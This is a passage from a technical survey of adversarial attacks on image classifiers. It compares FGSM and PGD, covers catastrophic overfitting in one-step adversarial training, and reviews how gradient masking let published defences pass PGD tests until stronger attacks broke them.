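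Their CIFAR-10 results show when this happens. They crafted images on networks with three kinds of training and tested them on a separate PGD-trained network:

| Training of the source network | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| FGSM | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| PGD | 67.0% | 64.2% |

The table covers only wide networks, but the pattern was the same when the source or the target was narrow. FGSM was stronger in all eight pairings whose source was not trained against PGD, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. PGD was stronger in all four pairings with a PGD-trained source, by 1.1 to 2.8 points. FGSM was stronger only where neither attack reduced accuracy much. For comparison, the wide target classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly.

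One possible explanation is that many small steps exploit details of the source network that the target doesn't share. The CW results fit this explanation. With white-box access on CIFAR-10, accuracy under CW was within a point of accuracy under 20-step PGD. When the researchers crafted the images on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 78.7% under CW and 64.2% under PGD.

In *MNIST Challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited the public to attack a PGD-trained network, releasing its code but keeping its weights secret. Perturbations made with PGD on a public network trained the same way left the secret network with 97.79% accuracy, and those made with FGSM on that public network left 97.66%. FGSM with the CW loss on architecture B lowered accuracy to 94.36%, and only two entries lowered it further. One ran PGD against three adversarially trained copies at once (93.54%),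 and the other, AdvGAN, used a neural network to generate the perturbations (92.76%). The choice of source network mattered far more than the choice between FGSM and PGD, so a benchmark that includes transfer attacks has to specify the source as well as the algorithm.

### Attacks that beat PGD with full access

Madry and colleagues published the secret weights in October 2017 and opened a leaderboard for white-box attacks, with PGD among the first entries. Anyone could now test the conjecture directly by trying to find errors that PGD had missed.

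One of the early successes was Distributionally Adversarial Attack (DAA), by Zheng and colleagues. PGD attacks each image on its own, whereas DAA moves a batch of 100 to 200 images together. In one version, it replaces the gradient for image i with

gᵢ = ∇L(xᵢ) + (c/M) · Σⱼ [K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · ∇L(xⱼ) + ∇K(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

and then takes a sign step and clips the result, as PGD does. Here M is the number of images in the batch, c sets the weight of the extra term, and K is close to 1 for similar images and close to 0 for very different ones. The last gradient is taken with respect to xⱼ. The first part of the sum lets an image borrow the gradients of similar images, and the second pushes similar images apart. With c = 0, DAA is the same as PGD. It uses no information beyond gradients, so the conjecture applies to it.

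The MNIST network kept about 90.5% accuracy under one run of DAA and about 92.5% under one run of PGD. With 50 starts each, the gap shrank to 0.7 points (88.79% and 89.49%). Zheng and colleagues show ten images that the network misclassified under DAA but not under any of the 50 PGD starts, so PGD misses some errors that a similar attack finds. The gap was larger on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, where accuracy after ten starts was 65.70% under DAA and 68.54% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, single runs gave nearly equal accuracy, 44.98% under DAA and 45.09% under PGD.

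A later entry combined DAA runs with several settings and reached 88.56% on MNIST, the figure also given in the published abstract by Zheng and colleagues. Some of those runs must have succeeded on images that the earlier attack (88.79%) missed, though part of the gain may come from running the attack more times.

Liu and Tsang replaced PGD's sign function, which moves every pixel by the same amount even if one gradient entry is a thousand times larger than another. They divide the gradient by its largest entry, multiply by a number such as 200, and round each entry to a nonzero whole number, so pixels with larger gradient entries move further. Adding this to DAA and using 100 starts lowered the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.32%.

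On CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget, the change mostly made PGD converge faster. After 10 steps, accuracy was 46.68% with the new gradients and 47.3% with ordinary PGD, but by 40 steps the two were about equal, and after 100 steps Liu and Tsang found no gain. The choice of representative attack for a benchmark would therefore depend on whether the two were compared after a few steps or after 100.

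The MNIST leaderboard kept by Madry and colleagues stayed open until May 2022. These are some of its white-box entries:

| Attack | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 starts | 2017 | 89.62% |
| First-order attack on the best-chosen target class | 2018 | 88.85% |
| DAA | 2018 | 88.79% |
| MultiTargeted | 2019 | 88.36% |
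| DAA with quantized gradients | 2019 | 88.32% |
| Square Attack | 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with a different way of choosing starts | 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | 2021 | 88.00% |

In nearly four years, researchers lowered accuracy 1.62 points (162 images) below what PGD reached with 50 starts. Giving PGD 50 starts instead of one had already lowered it by 2.90 points (290 images). The conjecture allows for small improvements like these. But a benchmark could rank two defences in the wrong order if their scores are a point apart and PGD's shortfall varies by that much from one network to another.

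Two of the better entries, MultiTargeted and the 2018 attack that chooses its target class, steer images towards particular wrong classes. This strengthens the case for keeping a targeted attack in the benchmark, though not necessarily ILC. ILC always targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which may be the hardest to reach on a robust network. A more flexible attack can look for the class that is easiest to reach.

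Square Attack falls outside the conjecture because it uses no gradients. It still found more errors than PGD with 50 starts, so PGD had missed some that were possible within the budget.

PGD left less room for improvement on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard of *CIFAR10 Challenge* (2017), a companion contest with a budget of ε = 8, lists 55.55% accuracy for FGSM, 47.04% for 20-step PGD with one start and 45.21% for PGD with ten starts. In August 2018, DAA led with 44.71%, half a percentage point below PGD with ten starts.

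The structure of the MNIST network may explain part of this difference. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything, and that each of these rescaled the image and set every value below a threshold to zero. Changing a pixel has no effect until its value crosses the threshold, so the gradient for that pixel is zero even when a larger change would matter. This is a mild form of gradient masking, and it would make extra starts and gradient-free search more useful on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

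### What theory explains

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, helps explain why PGD works for training. Training aims to lower the worst-case loss, but the trainer can compute a gradient only at a particular input. The theorem says that the gradient at the worst-case input is the right one to use. If we plot the loss against one weight of the network, each allowed change to the image gives its own curve, and the worst-case loss is the upper edge of all the curves. At any point, the slope of that edge is the slope of whichever curve is on top.

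The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition usually holds for deep networks, because their loss isn't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where PGD's local maximum is the highest point, and they found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. This helps explain how a network learns to resist PGD, but not why it should also resist other attacks.

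Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, studied whether PGD reaches a peak in the loss. It could stall at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but still rises in some directions. They analyzed a two-layer network with random weights and a squared-error loss, and limited perturbations to a small ℓ2 ball around the original image. With high probability, the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so every small step makes progress until PGD reaches the surface. The surface has no saddle points, so PGD then moves close to a local peak. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to 1/η², where η is the step size.

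They also show that the peaks have more similar heights when the inputs and the budget are scaled down together, and suggest that this partly explains the clustering Mądry and colleagues saw.

The proof covers networks very different from those in the experiments. The hidden layer's width must grow like d^(5/2), where d is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the layer would need about 520 million units, ignoring the constant factor. The network is also untrained, and the attack follows the gradient itself rather than its sign. Even under these conditions, Deng and colleagues prove only that PGD finds a local peak, and another gradient attack might find a higher one.

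### Loss curves and larger budgets

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small Fashion-MNIST networks against PGD, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2, and recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps on 3,000 images per network. The average final losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 was 8.35% for the first network and 68.24% for the second. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

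This comparison is weaker than it looks because the loss curves come from attacks with ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks with ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the two networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses went with similar accuracies. Durgule also ran only PGD, so the experiment doesn't test whether another gradient attack could do better.

The accuracies still show that a high score under PGD can't stand in for the score under any gradient attack with a larger budget, including PGD itself. When ε doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the first network's accuracy fell from 72.98% to 8.35% under the same kind of attack it had trained on. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar effect on MNIST, where their network's accuracy dropped sharply just above the training budget of 0.3.

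## Networks trained on FGSM that fail against PGD

Many networks trained on FGSM or another one-step attack withstand that attack well but have almost no accuracy under multi-step attacks.

### One-step training on ImageNet

When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on one-step ILC, they drew a new ε of up to 16 for each attacked image, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. They then compared the network with the same architecture trained on clean images alone:

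| Test attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step ILC | clean images | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step ILC | one-step ILC | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| BIM | clean images | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | one-step ILC | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| ILC | clean images | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| ILC | one-step ILC | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

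The network was nearly as accurate under the attack it trained on as on clean images (about 77%). Adversarial training raised its accuracy under full ILC by 5.8 points at ε = 2 and by about one point at ε = 8 and 16, but slightly lowered its accuracy under BIM.

Testing with more single-step attacks would not have exposed the problem, because robustness carried over from one single-step attack to another but not to attacks with many steps. In a shorter training run, a network trained on single-step ILC had 72–76% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 37–41% for a network without adversarial training.

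### Label leaking

When the researchers trained the network on FGSM instead, it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8. The attack therefore corrected the network's answer on at least 6,050 of the 50,000 test images.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking and explain it as follows:

1. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the true class, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that class.
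2. A single step produces simple, predictable patterns, and the network sees many of them during training together with the correct answers.
3. The network learns to recognize the class from the pattern.
4. At test time, FGSM uses the true class again and adds the same clue to the image.

The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true class, such as one-step ILC. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns are more varied.

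Another of their comparisons supports this account. FGSM can use the class the network predicts instead of the true class, which changes the attack only on images the network gets wrong. Networks trained on this version had just 40–43% accuracy under ordinary FGSM, compared with 79–85% for networks trained on ordinary FGSM. Most of the apparent robustness therefore seems to depend on the attack using the true label.

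Leaked labels may not be the whole explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in attacks made without true labels. It suggests that the gradient can reverse between the clean image and the attacked one, so a full step goes past a peak in the loss and ends at a lower loss.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) points out a more general flaw in one-step training. The loss on the images FGSM produces can be low either because no nearby input fools the network or because FGSM no longer finds the inputs that do. One-step attacks on networks trained this way produced images that even undefended networks classified easily. Undefended networks have never learned to recognize FGSM's patterns, so the attack must have become weaker.

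### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on FGSM can be fairly robust for many epochs (passes through the training set) and then suddenly lose nearly all its robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. The network overfits to the FGSM attack, and its accuracy under PGD falls to 0% even on the training images. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on the training images and worse on new ones.

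Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. It collapsed around epoch 23 of 30:

| Measure on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a similar network every few batches and found that the main drop in PGD accuracy took only about 75 batches. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

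Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the robustness to PGD. Since the training loss hardly changes along this line, minimizing it does little to move the weights back.

### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the budget if the gradient is the same everywhere inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with gradient alignment, the last row in the table above:

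average of cos(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y))

Here η is a random change within the budget. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so training on FGSM was almost as good as training on PGD. Afterward, the gradient at the original image was nearly useless for predicting how the loss would change elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

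In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at one fixed ε and attacked it with FGSM steps of different sizes. At ε = 8/255, for example, accuracy could drop sharply under a step of 2/255 but stay high under a step of 6/255. Training had lowered the loss near the point where its single step landed but left errors closer to the original image. Wong and colleagues found a matching pattern in PGD's perturbations, which tended to change pixels by less than the full ε on a collapsed network and by nearly the full ε on a robust one.

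The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

### Why a random start helps, and where it fails

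Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training often works if each attack starts from a random point in the budget. They tested networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using PGD with 50 steps and ten starts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
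| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

FGSM training took about 12 minutes and PGD training about 69. FGSM training can also produce genuine robustness. On small MNIST networks with ε = 0.1, verification proved a robust accuracy of 96.8% after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training.

Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped by showing the network a wider variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every perturbation to a corner of the budget, where FGSM's perturbations also lie. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety wasn't needed.

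They argue instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, which keeps it in a region where the linear approximation is more accurate. With step size α and d pixel values, the root-mean-square ℓ2 length is

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the length is about 7.1/255 · √d, compared with 8/255 · √d for plain FGSM. At α = 16/255, the step size at which the network in the table collapsed, the length is again 8/255 · √d. Cutting FGSM's step to 7/255, with no randomness, gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as a random start (45.60%). Both figures come from runs that stopped training early if the network began to collapse.

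If a random start only shortens the perturbation, FGSM training should still fail even with one once ε is large enough. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest ε at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255.

### Gradient alignment at larger budgets

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at x and x + η point in different directions. These are accuracies under PGD on CIFAR-10, with each network tested at the ε it trained on and no early stopping:

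| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

The 9.92% for two-step PGD is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the outcome varied greatly between runs. A second step makes collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

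GradAlign also prevented collapse at ε = 24/255 and 32/255, although at 32/255 the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly. GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower. PGD overestimated the robustness of networks trained with GradAlign. AutoAttack lowered their accuracy to 44.54% at ε = 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, which is 3.0 and 8.3 points below their accuracy under PGD.

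The budget at which training collapses also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, FGSM training with a random start had already failed at 8/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training worked at 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, accuracy under PGD was 20.6% after training without a random start and 0.1% after training with one. This is the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result, but it may be due to chance because the researchers did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

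### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls collapse a central obstacle to fast adversarial training, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that many fast methods can still suffer from it.

The best one-step methods now nearly match PGD training at ε = 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that LIET, a method that removes label information during training, has 26.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, while a version of PGD training has 26.9% and takes three times as long. At one setting on this dataset, a network trained with the paper's own remedy collapsed late in training. Another remedy, limiting the size of the weights, helped only partly in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), where the network could collapse again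 at any point.

Other recent methods check for the collapse or adjust the attack during training. Pan's method resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.45%. Teymourian and colleagues vary the step size according to the curvature of the loss. They also compare the gradient used for the attack with the gradient at the attacked image, both of which training already computes. In one run, these gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

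Pan's result and the CIFAR-100 comparison both use a budget of 8/255, at which a simple random start already works on CIFAR-10. They are therefore weak evidence about larger budgets. GradAlign's results show that at those budgets, one-step training can avoid collapse but still falls short of PGD training.

### Using the gap between FGSM and PGD

FGSM can't represent gradient attacks in a benchmark, because a network with no robustness to PGD can score highest under it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed network scored 86.7% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, while the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD.

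FGSM is still worth running next to PGD because it takes little compute and a wide gap between the two scores is a warning sign. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the losses under FGSM and PGD are close early in one-step training and separate when gradient masking sets in, but stay close throughout PGD training. In the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, the accuracy gap grew from 3.4 to 86.7 points. Higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images is an even clearer sign that the attack isn't working.

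A wide gap between accuracy under one-step and iterative attacks doesn't identify its cause. At ε = 8, the Inception network trained only on clean images had 27.2% accuracy under one-step ILC and 1.8% under full ILC, even though it had no defence. A network can also have a narrow gap without being robust, because some defences obscure the gradients that both FGSM and PGD use.

The comparison also requires a strong enough version of PGD. Wong and colleagues could detect collapse with five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images. By stopping training at that point, they kept 38.86% accuracy under full PGD instead of ending at zero. But Pan found that a network with 86% accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255 failed against ten steps. Three such steps can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from its starting point, less than the budget of 8/255, so a benchmark that shortens PGD this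 much to save time could miss the collapse.

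## Defences that passed PGD and failed against other attacks

PGD breaks networks trained on FGSM, but other defences can withstand PGD without being robust. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers re-tested more than twenty published defences and broke nearly all of them, although many had good reported accuracy under PGD.

### Gradient masking

A defence masks gradients when the gradient of its loss no longer leads an attacker to adversarial examples, even though the examples still exist. Networks can learn to do this during training, as in catastrophic overfitting. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes it unavoidable. They call the result obfuscated gradients and describe three forms:

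- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because part of the defence has no useful slope or causes numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices at test time, so a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a loop, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it far too large.

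Thermometer encoding, a defence that shatters gradients, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the pixel to 0.67 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, but raising it past 0.7 turns another zero into a one. To attack this defence, Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide an attack over many steps. For randomized defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

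They tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The papers behind four of them had reported these accuracies under attack:

| Defence | Form of masking | Reported | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 50% | 0% |
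| Image quilting and similar transformations | shattered, stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

Defense-GAN, the partly broken defence, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were PGD training, which kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and a related method that kept 15% at about half that budget.

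Obfuscated gradients can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training reportedly kept 80% accuracy under a version of PGD adapted to the encoding, compared with 47% for PGD training alone. Under the new attack, its accuracy fell to 30%. The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was too weak, because images crafted on another network lowered accuracy to 67%, and a white-box attack should easily have lowered it further.

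### Adversarial logit pairing and too few steps

A network's logits are the class scores that it turns into probabilities. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks on clean and attacked images and added a penalty for giving the two versions of an image different logits:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ D(z(xᵢ), z(x′ᵢ))

Here J is the usual adversarial training loss, m is the number of images in the batch, z gives the logits, x′ᵢ is the attacked version of image xᵢ, D measures how much the logits differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

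On ImageNet with ε = 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy, compared with 3.9% for PGD training without the penalty. Both figures are the worst result over eight kinds of attack, including PGD and ILC. But none of the attacks took more than 10 steps, and no step was larger than 2/255, so an attack could move a pixel value by at most 20/255 from its starting point, while the allowed range is 32/255 wide. Running eight attacks did not solve this problem because they were similar and had the same limits.

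Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from the released evaluation code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 sharply lowered accuracy. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps, with a randomly chosen target class for each image. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network classified 98.6% of the images as the attacker's chosen class. The penalty had made the loss bumpier around some images, so PGD needed more steps to find an adversarial example.

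The figures of 27.9% and 0.6% come from different networks, since Kannan and colleagues said they had obtained their result with unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) made a cleaner comparison in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, where they attacked one released model on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy was 31.8% with 10 PGD steps, 10.0% with 400 steps of twice the size, and 3.6% when they repeated the longer attack from 100 starts.

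Adversarial logit pairing may still give a little real robustness. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, Mosbach and colleagues' strongest attack left 10.5% accuracy on a network trained with logit pairing, compared with 7.3% on one trained the same way without it.

### A gradient-free attack that beat PGD

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take less compute because they need no adversarial examples during training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Mosbach and colleagues trained MNIST networks with both methods and attacked them with PGD and with SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues had used to break several defences. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by comparing loss values at random nearby points.

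The budget was 76.5 on the 0–255 scale, which is the usual 0.3 for MNIST:

| Attack | Logit squeezing | Clean logit pairing | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 | 70.6% | 62.4% | 95.2% |
| SPSA, 200 steps | 54.1% | 44.8% | 92.9% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50 | 39.0% | 29.1% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 4.1% | 88.0% |

SPSA outperformed PGD with default settings by 16.5 points on logit squeezing and 17.6 on clean logit pairing. However, a single run of PGD with more and larger steps beat SPSA by about 15 points on both networks, even though SPSA's batch size of 8,192 gave it far more computation per step. The gradient was therefore still useful, and the default PGD attack failed because its steps were too small and too few. Both defences create many small peaks in the loss, where PGD with small steps probably got stuck.

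For some images, PGD also needed a favourable start to reach a loss high enough to guarantee an error. On the ordinary and PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, 100,000 starts ended at nearly the same loss. A number of restarts that is ample for one network can therefore be far too small for another. Running 200 steps from each of 10,000 starts takes two million gradient computations per image, which is 50,000 times as many as the default attack and more than a benchmark can run on every image.

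Weak attack settings can also change which defence scores higher. Under default PGD, adding adversarial logit pairing to PGD training raised MNIST accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6%. Under the strongest attack, it lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Each test used 1,000 images, so the second difference is only 23 images.

### Steps that are too small

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. One, called ensemble diversity, combines several networks and trains them to give different probabilities to the wrong classes. The original paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using PGD with 10 steps of size ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack one setting at a time:

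| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three starts | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack repeated | 0% |

With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. This may also explain the original paper's odd finding that BIM was often stronger than PGD. A random start can put a pixel on the wrong side of its original value, and PGD then has too few steps to reach the opposite edge.

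Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not help further. The Brendel & Bethge attack broke the remaining images. Unlike PGD, it starts with a heavily distorted image that the model gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original. PGD's settings caused most of the false robustness here, but a benchmark with even a well-tuned PGD would have reported 7% robustness instead of 0%.

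### The wrong loss

Changing the attack's loss function broke a defence based on the Max-Mahalanobis center loss. The defence's network turns an image into a list of features, g(x), and picks the class i whose fixed target μᵢ is nearest to g(x).

The original evaluation treated the negative distances as logits and ran attacks such as PGD on the cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. A gap of 200 gives each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the cross-entropy and its gradient are almost exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

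They then dropped the cross-entropy and moved the features directly towards the target of a wrong class t, by minimizing

‖g(x′) − μₜ‖²

The attack used a new loss and targeted each wrong class in turn. At ε = 0.031, it reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. Some of this drop may come from targeting each class separately, since that and the new loss were introduced together.

An attack can also fail because its loss is easy to optimize but does not match what the attack needs to achieve. Asymmetrical adversarial training adds one detector per class to a classifier and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. An attack must therefore make the classifier predict a wrong class and raise the score of that class's detector. The original attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all wrong classes, which could belong to a class the classifier had not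 predicted. Tramèr and colleagues targeted the same class in the classifier and the detector, repeated the attack for every wrong class, and lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%. Extra steps could not have fixed the original attack, because increasing its loss did not always bring it closer to success.

### The wrong gradient

PGD failed against k-Winners-Take-All whatever the step size or number of steps. This defence keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, which makes the loss jump. The gradient describes the loss only up to the nearest jump and gives no information about the jump itself.

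Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly noised copies of the image at each step, which gave them the overall slope of the loss across many plateaus. On CIFAR-10, 100 steps of this attack reduced accuracy from a reported 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The defence had therefore removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally gives.

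### Bad tuning or a limit of gradient attacks

Against logit squeezing, clean logit pairing and ensemble diversity, PGD with the same loss but better settings found most of the errors that the original PGD runs had missed. Against the Max-Mahalanobis defence, a gradient attack with a suitable loss worked. These results don't contradict the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that other first-order attacks will do little better than PGD, because the original PGD runs were poor. But a score under "PGD" is of little use unless we know the settings.

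Thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All come closer to showing a real limit of PGD, because the model's own gradient at the image contains almost no useful information. The attacks that broke these defences still used gradients, but took them from a smooth substitute or from many nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a defender rounds the logits of an ordinary network very finely. The gradient is then zero or undefined everywhere, so PGD fails at any setting, but an attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing outputs at points further apart.

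Using many steps, several starts and more than one loss can prevent bad tuning in a benchmark's attacks. These measures don't help when the gradients are useless, in which case the benchmark needs a gradient-free attack, or someone to work out a substitute for the gradient of each new defence.

### Sanity checks

Some results are impossible if the attacks are working properly, so they can reveal a faulty test even when nobody knows how to break the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend these checks:

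| What should happen | What it suggests if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | The iterative attack is stuck or has a bad step size |
| White-box attacks beat gradient-free and transfer attacks | The defence masks gradients |
| Random search finds no errors that other attacks miss | The other attacks need improvement |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The attack has not converged |
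| A larger budget lowers accuracy | The attack is flawed |
| With no limit on the change, accuracy falls to 0% | The attack is applied incorrectly |
| Adaptive attacks beat all others | The adaptation to the defence is poor |

Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image in a random search. They say white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million.

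These checks would have revealed several of the failures above. Adversarial logit pairing fails the check on the number of steps. Logit squeezing fails the comparison with a gradient-free attack when PGD runs with its default settings, and thermometer encoding fails the comparison with a transfer attack.

Another defence combines many small classifiers through an error-correcting code. Its reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5 was impossible, because that budget is large enough to turn every image grey. The defence's paper had presented the fall in accuracy with increasing budget as proof that the defence didn't mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to an unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials in the implementation. They removed it, switched to a margin-based loss, targeted each wrong class from five starting points, and kept any adversarial example found at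 any step of PGD. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

An unusually large gap between the success rates of two attacks can also indicate a bug. When one detector of adversarial examples was evaluated, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with a margin loss, although the two normally differ by a few points at most. The code had left out PGD's sign function, so each step was proportional to the gradient. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient can be 100,000 times smaller on a confident prediction than on an uncertain one.

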